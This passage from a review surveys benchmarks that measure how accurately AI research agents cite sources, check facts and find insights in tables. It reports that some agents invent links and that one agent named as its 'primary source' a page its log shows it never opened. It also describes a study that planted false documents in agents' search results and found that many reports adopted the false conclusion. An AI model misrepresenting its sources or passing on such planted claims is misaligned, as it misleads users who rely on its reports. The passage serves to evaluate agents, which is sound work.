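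In the worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which match a mark in the support grid, so its citation accuracy is 4 / 7 = 0.57. The grid has ten marks, so *citation thoroughness*, the share of possible correct citations that the answer includes, is 4 / 10 = 0.40. Thoroughness can be a harsh measure because, if three sources support the same statement, an agent that cites only the best one gets credit for a third of them.

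The audit used 303 questions, 168 of them on debated issues and the rest from experts in various fields. These are results for three research products in August 2025:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate answers that give only one side | 54.7% | 63.1% | 80.1% |
| Debate answers that are one-sided and very confident | 15.2% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Statements relevant to the question | 87.5% | 22.5% | 12.4% |
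| Listed sources that the answer never cites | 0.0% | 57.5% | 14.5% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Listed sources needed to cover the supported statements | 87.5% | 5.5% | 33.1% |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5% | 9.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-5 did best on most of these, but some of the other figures need caution. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3 percent in the study's text, ten points lower than in the table. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. It had about six citations per answer, so an accuracy of 58 percent means three or four were correct, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. These figures are consistent only if nearly all the correct citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

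The judge's support verdicts are less reliable than FACT's. They had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks. About 15 percent of the sources wouldn't load, and the team excluded them from calculations that need the page's text.

### How partial support changes the ranking

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearch-ReportEval, which scores each pair of claim and source 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0 if it partly supports it and −1 if it doesn't support it at all. The *average support score* is the mean of these scores, and the *strong support rate* is the share of pairs that score 1. If the page that won't load counts as no support, the grocery report has an average support score of (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.38 and a strong support rate of 5 / 8 = 0.63.

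Together, the two figures reveal how many citations gave partial support. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none. OpenAI's product had a strong support rate of 0.71 and an average of 0.49, so 22 percent of its citations had no support and the remaining 7 percent had partial support. The same calculation works for the other products, which the team tested in August and September 2025:

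| Product | Full support | Partial | None | Accuracy in FACT | Accuracy in DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 81% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | not tested | not tested |

OpenAI ranks first if only full support counts. If partial support also counts, it ranks last with 78 percent, behind Gemini at 91 and Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen at 86 each. OpenAI also ranked behind Gemini and Perplexity in FACT, which may be because FACT's judge had to answer yes or no and usually accepted partial support. This is a guess, since the tests used different questions, judges and product versions. But anyone who claims that one product cites more accurately than another needs to say how they counted partly supported statements such as number 6.

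Qwen's lead in the average support score (0.55) also deserves some caution. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and the team adjusted the judge's instructions to match experts' scores on 120 reports, all written by Qwen. The judge, GPT-4o, still differed from the experts by 0.29 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Dead and invented links

A link may be broken because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish these cases by looking up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classify a link as *stale* if the archive has a copy. If it has none, they classify the link as *hallucinated*, meaning that the model probably invented it.

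In the 2025 reports from DeepResearch Bench, 18.5 percent of Gemini's links failed and 13.3 percent had no archived copy. For OpenAI's deep research product, 10.1 percent failed and 3.5 percent had no archived copy, so most of its broken links had once worked. Four OpenAI models with ordinary search had no broken links that had once worked, which suggests that they made up every link that failed.

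Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, partly because they don't count pages that block automated visitors as broken. But the archive is incomplete, so some real pages it never saved must count as invented, and the figures could be either too low or too high.

Newer models still produced broken links in answers to experts' questions, at rates of 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers gave the models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, confirmed broken links fell below 1 percent for all three. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of the links, but most of those sampled worked in a real browser.

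Invented links seem to be rarer in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines chats donated by 613 people. Among links that came from search results, 2.0 percent of ChatGPT's were probably invented, 1.7 percent of DeepSeek's, 1.1 percent of Claude's and 0.3 percent of Grok's. The researchers couldn't verify another 8 to 10 percent. Most of these chats were ordinary conversations, so the lower rates don't show that research products have improved.

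Asking a language model whether a reference is real is less reliable than looking it up. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged 100 references, half of which were invalid. The models averaged 38 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A statement can be true even if the link cited for it is broken. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's purchase of the software company Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that had apparently never existed. A checker that counts every failed link as "not support" gives this statement the same score as a fabrication, while one that leaves out failed links lets an agent invent sources without penalty. Reporting failed links separately would avoid both problems.

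### Working links that don't support the text

By 2026, the more common problem was that a link worked and led to a page on the right subject, but the page didn't support the statement. Onweller and colleagues, at the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models in the same research software. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the statement, and whether it supported the specific facts. They called the last check "Fact Check", but it measures citation support because it compares the statement only with the cited page.

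| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The scores in the last column are probably too low. Applying one citation to every preceding sentence pairs some statements with sources the model may not have meant to cite for them, and the judge marks a statement as unsupported if the evidence is uncertain. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. These problems affect all the models, though, so they don't easily explain the 38-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5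 Mini. The test predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

More searching made citations less likely to support their statements. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent and Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58 percent, though the links remained relevant. Onweller's team suggests that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. The samples may be small, since Opus's scores with ten calls (92.3 percent relevant and 74.4 percent supported) match 36 and 29 out of 39. But GPT-5.4's drop is too large to dismiss, and it is a problem for agents promoted for reading more sources.

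Other tests find fewer failures. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical questions, almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9 percent of the real papers didn't support the claims they were cited for. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text. *Deep FinResearch Bench* reports that readers couldn't verify 10 to 20 percent of claims from their citations. One report said the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and linked to the regulator's page, which gave the date as 3 November. This citation would pass both a link check and a relevance check.

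### Errors that a citation check can't catch

Statement 9 in the grocery report is false, because a new law forbids the chain from using self-employed drivers. The statement has no citation, so the judge never checks it. Citation recall shows that the report has uncited statements, but not whether they are true.

Amani and colleagues compared each claim in a chatbot's answer with all the pages its searches returned to find where the claim came from. On three of the four platforms, 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any of the pages. In ChatGPT's answers, an LLM judge gave these unsupported claims an average of 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the citation next to them. The judge's accuracy scores are rough, and even people found support hard to judge. Three annotators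 agreed on only 78 percent of pairs. Still, the result suggests that readers most need to check uncited claims.

A citation can also misrepresent how the agent got its information. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report by the model MiniMax M3 that named a Volkswagen page as the "primary source" for the company's sustainability ratings. According to its log, the agent had never opened that address. A citation check would still accept the citation if the page existed and contained the right numbers.

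The 12 percent figure in statement 2 is wrong, but the statement passes every check so far because the trade article exists, is relevant and gives the same figure as the report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no current benchmark follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most in checking claims that could change the judge's assessment. Its software checks the cited pages first, runs a limited search for other evidence if necessary, and records what it couldn't resolve. In the grocery report, a search might find the regional sales data that the trade article misreported.

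## Whether the claims in a report are true

Unlike a citation check, a fact-check compares a statement with the best available evidence, which may contradict the cited page. A statement can therefore pass one check and fail the other:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page supports it | The largest rival charges $6.99 per delivery, according to its own price list | Online orders are 12 percent of sales in the region, according to a trade article that got the figure wrong |
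| The cited page doesn't support it | Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion, with a link to a page that never existed | The UK regulator closed its Amazon investigation in February 2024, with a link to a page that gives 3 November |

The bottom two examples come from *Deep FinResearch Bench*. The grocery report's uncited claim that the chain can use self-employed drivers doesn't fit in either row, but a fact-check can still show that it is false.

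### From biographies to research reports

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the method that many later fact-checks of long texts build on. It splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. The early tests checked biographies against Wikipedia. If a biography contains 20 atomic facts and Wikipedia supports 15, the biography scores 0.75. The score measures precision, so a model can raise it by writing less.

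SAFE (2024) searched for evidence with Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE rewrites each atomic fact so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones, searches for evidence on the rest and gives a verdict. *VeriScore* (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore's developers thought SAFE's relevance filter removed too many claims worth checking.

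These methods inherit assumptions that suit biographies better than research reports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the original score: whether the source supports a fact is indisputable, every fact is equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These mostly hold when checking a person's birthplace against Wikipedia. But a report on grocery delivery draws on sources that disagree, and an error in the cost of an order matters far more than an error in the year a rival opened.

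Claims in research reports also depend more on context and reasoning. "The cost fell by 8 percent" means little without the sentence before it. The claim that delivery breaks even at 40 orders a day may not appear on any web page, because the agent worked it out from wages, fees and van leases. To check it, someone has to find those figures and redo the calculation.

Splitting such claims into smaller ones doesn't always help. *VeriScore* found that claims outside biographies are often long even after splitting, and that a checker is likely to mark long claims as inconclusive. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed because splitting can improve accuracy but also introduces errors. *ElementCheck* (2026), which keeps each sentence whole, classified claims more accurately than *VeriScore*, but it only partly handles claims about causes and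 evidence spread over several paragraphs.

### How well experts label claims

To test a fact-checker, researchers need claims with known labels. Huang and colleagues, who made DeepFact, tested whether experts could supply the labels. They recruited PhD students who had published on the reports' subjects. Each student wrote six research questions and chose three of the resulting reports to check, one each from OpenAI's product, Gemini and an open-source agent. The team selected 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful.

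About a quarter of the claims the students saw were hidden tests with known answers. The team made the false ones by altering real sentences, for example by changing "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one in every 300". The true ones were narrow claims that the team had checked against their sources.

The experts labelled only 60.8 percent of the 143 hidden test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Of these claims, 120 are false, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. The experts labelled 87 correctly, which means they must have accepted at least 33 false claims. The team had designed the alterations to be easy to miss, and the experts might do better on ordinary errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat one expert's label as the truth.

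### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues' answer is to let fact-checkers challenge the labels. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. *Start.* Experts give each claim a label (supported, inconclusive or contradictory) and, in later rounds, a written reason for any change. A sentence takes the worst label of any of its parts.
2. *Run.* A fact-checking agent, the challenger, labels the same claims.
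3. *Challenge.* Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own label with evidence.
4. *Audit.* An expert or a trusted agent compares the two arguments and accepts the new label only if its argument is stronger.
5. *Score.* The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the team scores the challenger against that version.

In the grocery example, an expert might have labelled the 12 percent figure "supported" after reading the trade article. A challenger that found the official sales data would submit it, and the auditor would probably change the label to "contradictory".

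The experts went through one round alone and three rounds as auditors. The agents were SmolAgents, a general open-source system, and the team's own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval:

| Round | Agent that the experts audited | Hidden tests labelled correctly | Claims that needed expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 |
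| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

In round 1, experts switched 80 percent of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, but kept their label 83 percent of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong, so they weren't simply copying the agents. The audited labels were also more accurate than the agent's own, which were right on about 73 percent of the hidden tests.

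Some of the improvement may have come from experts looking at the same claims again. The experts didn't recheck their labels without an agent in any round, so we can't separate the effect of the agent's evidence from that of extra time.

The finished benchmark contains 944 claims from 20 reports. Apart from the deliberately altered ones, 27 percent of the claims in the test set are unsupported. This isn't the error rate of a typical report, because the team chose claims that were more likely to be wrong. The errors are instructive, though:

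- One report said a 2024 trial had found that 75 percent of US participants preferred an injected HIV drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the cited press release didn't mention it.
- Another said that positive emotions correlated with students' engagement at 0.798. The study had measured positive and negative emotions together.
- A third called a machine learning method the "most promising" approach to scheduling in unpredictable conditions. Recent reviews describe it as promising but don't establish that it beats the alternatives, so the label is "inconclusive".

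A checker that looks for matching words could easily accept the second example, since the number is correct.

### How DeepFact-Eval compares with other fact-checkers

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand a claim, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then looks in each document for answers to specific follow-up questions, because a summary may leave out a detail needed to judge the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

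Huang and colleagues compared it with other methods on the 621 test claims, counting both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" claims as unsupported. In the table, precision and recall measure how well each method picks out the supported claims. All the methods used GPT-4.1 unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | Negligible |
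| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE, which searches repeatedly until confident | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | Not given |

About 59 percent of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would do slightly better than VeriScore, SAFE or FIRE. SAFE and VeriScore often reject a true claim because no search snippet states it directly. GPT Researcher accepts almost any claim if it finds material on the same subject.

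The comparison puts the older methods at somewhat of a disadvantage because they judge atomic facts, and the team counted a sentence as unsupported if a method rejected any of its facts. A method that correctly accepts each true fact 90 percent of the time would accept a true sentence with five facts only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). This may explain part of their low recall, but anyone using these methods to judge whole sentences would face the same problem.

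Checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $232 with the full version of DeepFact-Eval, or about $42 if the claims are checked in groups of ten. These costs may be reasonable for a decision about a fleet of vans, but they are high for routine use.

DeepFact-Eval can miss important evidence, or find the right source but overlook a detail. For instance, it accepted a sentence that was mostly correct but wrongly described Natural Questions, a set of test questions, as requiring several steps of reasoning.

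DeepFact-Eval can also accept a false claim because a page misdescribes another source. One report said that researchers had proposed training a special model to evaluate long texts, and it faithfully cited a paper that described earlier work this way. DeepFact-Eval is designed to look beyond citations, but it accepted the claim. An expert checked the earlier work and found that it had only used existing models as judges.

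### Labels that may favour the verifier

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in rounds 2 and 3, so its arguments helped shape the labels on which it later ranked first. If it favors certain sources or interprets vague claims generously, and its arguments persuaded the experts, the benchmark will now reward the same biases. The team didn't use the competing methods in the table to challenge the final labels, because none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden tests.

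Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and have several safeguards. The experts didn't know how good each agent was, and the team told them that the agents made errors and that their own earlier labels contained some too. The hidden tests have answers that don't depend on any challenger, so a fall in accuracy on them would show that the labels were getting worse. The team publishes each version with a record of changes and plans a new expert audit whenever updates have altered more than 5 percent of the labels.

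The hidden tests are the most convincing of these safeguards. DeepFact-Eval did best on them too, so its first place probably doesn't depend on labels that it influenced. The size of its lead is less certain, because most of the hidden tests are altered sentences and might not reveal a bias on the vague or disputed claims where a persuasive argument matters most.

About a month after the audits, the experts rechecked their labels and agreed with 92.7 percent of their earlier decisions. But they could see the agents' verdicts and arguments, so this mainly shows that they were consistent. A new group of experts who saw no agent's argument would be a better test. The risk that agents sway the labels may also grow, because the team plans to use agents for most future audits and experts only for periodic checks.

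Results on older datasets offer some outside evidence. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 84.6 percent of the time. After re-examining the disagreements, the team estimated the true accuracy at 94.7 percent. Some of the old labels were clearly questionable. One marked "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the cited study had only found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, and its data suggested a higher risk for people with a rare one. However, rechecking only the disagreements can't lower the verifier's score, because it misses claims that the verifier and the old label both got wrong.

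### Fact-checking whole reports

DeepFact tests fact-checkers, while DeepResearchEval uses one to compare research products. Its fact-checker is an agent built on GPT-5 mini that extracts statements, with or without citations, and takes up to 30 steps to search for evidence on them. The score is the share of statements the agent labels "right". ReportBench also checks whether uncited statements are true. MiroEval includes a factuality score and also examines agents' research process.

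The team collected 100 reports from each of nine products in the second half of 2025. The figures for right, wrong and unknown statements are averages per report:

| Product | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
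| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 | 37.5 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72.4% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 56.1 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |

Perplexity came last in this test but had a citation accuracy of 90 percent in Du and colleagues' FACT test earlier that year. These results show why a high citation score isn't enough to call a product accurate. They don't prove that Perplexity accurately cites unreliable pages, because the tests used different tasks and probably different versions of the product.

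The "unknown" label makes the scores hard to interpret, because an unknown statement may be invented or may be a correct fact from a page that the checker couldn't find. If every unknown statement in Perplexity's reports were true, 85 percent of their statements would be correct instead of 59 percent. For Manus, the share would rise from 82 to 96 percent.

Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the checker agreed with them on 73 percent when "wrong" and "unknown" counted as one category. An expert with help from GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disputed statements and sided with the checker on 70 percent. As in DeepFact, people seem to miss evidence that an agent finds. But the language model's help makes the second check less independent, and 80 statements is a small sample. The differences of 0.2 points between OpenAI, DeepSeek and Gemini are too small to be meaningful.

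In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues' fact-checking software passes its findings to the judges who assess the report, rather than calculating a separate score for truth. This concentrates effort on claims that matter to the answer, but a reader can't tell from the final score how many claims were false.

### What DEER means by factuality

*DEER*, from LG AI Research, checks statements in reports on 50 expert-level tasks. It first sorts claims into six types:

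| Type | Claim | Does DEER check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | Repeats something from the report | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | No |

For types B and C, a language model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citations. If one sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a new solar panel and the next explains why the panel is efficient, DEER checks both against the same source. In the reports the team examined, only 62.5 percent of the claims of types A to C had their own citations. Following the links between sentences raised the share DEER could check to about 91 percent.

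DEER's "claim factuality" score is the share of these claims that the cited source supports, so it measures citation support, though over more of the report. Type F claims don't count towards this score. They lower a separate score for how much of the report has evidence, but so do claims that need no citation. The grocery report's statement about self-employed drivers would be type F, so DEER would not detect that it was false, whereas DeepResearchEval's agent would at least search for the law.

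The checker also makes a fair number of mistakes. People labelled 82 sampled claims as supported and 5 as unsupported, and DEER's chosen setup agreed with 77 percent of these labels. Accepting every claim would have matched 94 percent of them. The setup got 20 claims wrong, and at most 5 of those were unsupported claims it accepted, so it rejected at least 15 supported ones. It did better, at 88.5 percent, on a set to which the team had added deliberately false claims. DEER seems fairly good at catching false claims, but its factuality scores are probably too low.

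DEER combines claim factuality with measures such as the reliability and variety of sources into a score for "information integrity". OpenAI's product scored 6.97 out of 10, Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary search 6.92, and Gemini's research product 5.90. Models without search scored between 1.07 and 2.33, mostly because the score depends on sources and a model that can't search has few usable ones to cite. These low scores don't mean that most of the models' statements were false.

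### False documents among the sources

Agents can also pick up false claims from the sources they read. In July 2026, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested this with 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For each task, the researchers chose a conclusion they had confirmed was false and added plausible documents supporting it, called *distractors*, to the agent's search results. They did this in a closed test system and published nothing false on the web.

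The study tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. A report counted as a failure only if it adopted the false conclusion as its own, not if it mentioned or rejected it. The judge's verdicts matched people's on 99.7 percent of 300 reports, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

No report reached the false conclusion without the distractors, but 54.7 percent did with one. Adding more made little difference, as the rate with five was 58.3 percent. The position of the documents in the search results also had little effect.

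Timing had a much larger effect. The rate was 40.5 percent when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2 percent when they arrived partway through, and 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the agent combined its findings. An agent that meets a false claim late has fewer chances to find contrary evidence and may put the claim straight into the report.

Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. The researchers couldn't change its web search, so they supplied the documents as files from the user. An agent may reasonably give more weight to its user's files than to an unfamiliar web page. But the rate with three documents fell to 8 percent when they appeared to come from institutions with little authority.

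The false documents weren't impossible to recognise. Five language models with web search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, had labelled every one of them misleading when asked to check it. The same models often failed to make that check while they were writing a report. The researchers tried two remedies on DeerFlow, with three false documents per task:

| Verification | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, by model |
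|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instructions to verify important claims during research | 37–57% |
| A second agent that checks and corrects the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Verification helped some models more than others. For Intern-S1-Pro, the two remedies together (62 percent) did slightly worse than either alone (57 and 58 percent). The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. Any fact-checker that searches the web has this weakness. If the grocery report and the fact-checker rely on the same mistaken trade article, the checker will mark the 12 percent figure as right.

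These percentages show that an agent's accuracy on ordinary sources is a poor guide to how it will handle a convincing false one. They don't measure how often agents reach false conclusions in everyday use, because a relevant false document was always available in the tests.

### Omissions, emphasis and confidence

Huang and colleagues list omitted counter-evidence as a common error, but a fact-checker has no sentence to label when something is left out. In DeepResearchEval, DeepSeek's reports had the third-highest share of correct statements but the lowest score for quality, which includes coverage. Manus ranked first for accuracy and second to last for quality.

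Omissions are hard to check even in a short text. *One note in three* (2026) audited AI-written medical notes and confirmed 24.6 percent of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1 percent of the suspected omissions. The suspicions about omissions may have been wrong more often, but confirming an omission also requires judging what the note should have contained. That is probably harder for a research report, which covers far more than one appointment.

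True statements can also give a false impression. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who says they have never lost a game of chess, which is true only because they have never played. In the grocery report, "two nearby chains stopped delivering in 2025" is true but would mislead the manager if five others had expanded. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines a misleading statement as one that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported.

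Splitting a text into atomic facts can hide such implications. For example, "The rival raised its fee, and orders fell by a tenth" becomes two true facts, and the suggestion that the higher fee caused the fall is lost. *SoK* points out more generally that a split can keep a text true but lose what a reader would infer from it. A checker that reads whole sentences is more likely to notice these implications, but emphasis often depends on the whole report.

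The benchmarks only partly check whether a report states its claims with the right level of confidence. DeepFact can mark "the most promising approach" as inconclusive when the evidence supports only "a promising approach". But it leaves out speculation and forecasts, which are often what a manager needs most. DeepResearchEval gives a correct claim the same label whether the agent called it certain or possible.

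A direct test of whether an agent's confidence is justified would group its statements by how confident they sound and check what share of each group turned out to be true. If an agent writes that 20 things will "almost certainly" happen and only 12 do, it is overconfident, even if it cited every source correctly. DeepFact, DeepResearchEval and DEER don't include this test. For forecasts, researchers would also have to wait for the outcomes, so the results would come after the grocery chain had bought its vans.

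## Finding insights in tables

Unlike most fact-checks, benchmarks based on tables can detect omissions, because their makers know what a good analyst should notice. The agent gets only a table and a broad goal, so it has to decide what to investigate and which results matter.

### Four types of insight

InsightBench, by Sahu and colleagues, uses four types of insight, and a table can establish some more fully than others. The examples below come from its records of technical incidents, such as server outages and broken printers.

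| Type | Question | Example | What the table can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened? | How incidents divide among categories over a year | The whole answer |
| Diagnostic | Why did it happen? | The most common words in incident descriptions | Where the problem is, but often not its cause |
| Predictive | What will happen? | The future number of incidents | How the trend would continue if nothing changed |
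| Prescriptive | What should we do? | Ways to prevent the expected increase | Which problem to address, but not whether a remedy would work |

In the first tests, agents scored 0.52 to 0.62 on descriptive insights and progressively lower on diagnostic, prescriptive and predictive ones. The low scores for predictions are hard to interpret because the records are made up. There are no later events to check a forecast against, so the judge can only compare it with the benchmark makers' forecast.

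### How InsightBench plants its trends

InsightBench has 100 tables and 475 expected insights. The tables imitate records from ServiceNow's business software and cover incidents, equipment, staff, expenses and company goals. The makers built them in four steps:

1. They chose a type of record and the columns to include.
2. They used a formula to plant a trend in one or more columns. To make incidents take longer to resolve, for example, they set the resolution time to 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the table).
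3. They filled most other columns with random draws from lists of plausible values. A language model wrote text such as incident descriptions.
4. Experts wrote a specific goal and an analysis of each table, with questions, code, charts, insights and a summary that recommends actions.

Twenty volunteers with basic data science skills checked the material and rated it 4 out of 5 on average. Thirty tables are classed as easy, 36 as medium and 34 as hard. Easy tables mostly require looking up values and basic analysis, while hard ones need several intermediate calculations or major changes to the data.

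Sahu and colleagues also varied the slope in one table to test how strong a trend had to be for agents to notice it. No model found the trend at slopes below 0.1. Above that, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo found it every time, and Llama 3 70B about half the time. But some planted trends are much easier to notice. In one table, an agent correctly reported that the average resolution time rose from 113 hours to 3,151 hours in about a year and a half. A manager would probably notice a 28-fold increase without an agent's help, so finding it is weak evidence that the agent could find a subtler trend.

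### Matching the agent's insights to the expected ones

An LLM judge compares each expected insight with every insight the agent produced and keeps the highest score. The *insight-level score* averages these best matches:

insight-level score = sum of the best match for each expected insight / number of expected insights

This is a form of insight recall with partial credit. The *summary-level score* comes from a single comparison between the agent's summary and the expert's.

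Suppose a grocery version of the benchmark contains these monthly averages:

| Month | City: cost per order | City: refunds per 100 orders | Suburbs: cost per order | Suburbs: refunds per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $11.00 | 3 | $12.00 | 3 |
| February | $11.20 | 2 | $12.80 | 4 |
| March | $10.90 | 4 | $13.60 | 3 |
| April | $11.10 | 5 | $14.40 | 2 |
| May | $11.00 | 4 | $15.20 | 3 |
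| June | $10.90 | 7 | $16.00 | 3 |

The makers planted the suburban costs with the formula 12 + 0.8 × months since January. They drew the refunds at random, and the city figures happen to rise. The agent reports two insights, and the judge compares them with the two that the makers expected:

| Expected insight | Agent: suburban cost per order rose from $12 to $16 | Agent: city refunds rose from 3 to 7 per 100 orders | Best match |
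|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban costs are rising steadily | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| City costs are stable | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The insight-level score is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. The refund finding is true of the table but doesn't raise the score, which would be the same if the agent had omitted the finding, or had misread the column and reported that city refunds were falling. InsightBench doesn't penalise false insights, so agents have little incentive to leave out doubtful ones.

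The real judge also gives small scores to insights that miss the point. In one example, the expected insight was that the HR department's number of users was only weakly correlated with its spending on computers. The agent only counted HR's computers and servers, and its answer scored 0.18. By contrast, a statement that HR's equipment cost $4,874 on average, compared with $1,967 elsewhere, scored 0.81 against the expected insight that HR's costs were significantly higher.

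Comparing every pair takes time, so the team also tried having the judge match the two lists in one step. This lowered AgentPoirot's score with GPT-4o from 0.57 to 0.43 on ten tables, because the judge often overlooked the best match. In one case, the agent reported the planted rise in resolution times, but the judge matched the expected insight with a list of averages by priority.

### AgentPoirot and the 2024 results

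Sahu and colleagues built AgentPoirot as a baseline agent. It reads the column names, data types and basic statistics, asks three broad questions, and writes code to answer each. It then asks four follow-up questions for each broad one and summarises the resulting 3 × (1 + 4) = 15 insights. The team compared it with Pandas Agent, a tool for answering questions about tables, which they adapted to choose its own questions.

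| Agent | Insight-level score | Summary-level score |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot with GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| AgentPoirot with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Pandas Agent with GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| AgentPoirot with Llama 3 70B | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| AgentPoirot with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| AgentPoirot with GPT-4o and a generic goal | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Replacing the expert's specific goal with a request for interesting insights lowered the insight-level score by 0.20, twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. An agent given the specific goal therefore has less to work out about what to investigate. But the expected insights are also based on that goal, so an agent with a generic goal may find other real patterns and get no credit for them. Its lower score doesn't necessarily mean that its analysis was worse.

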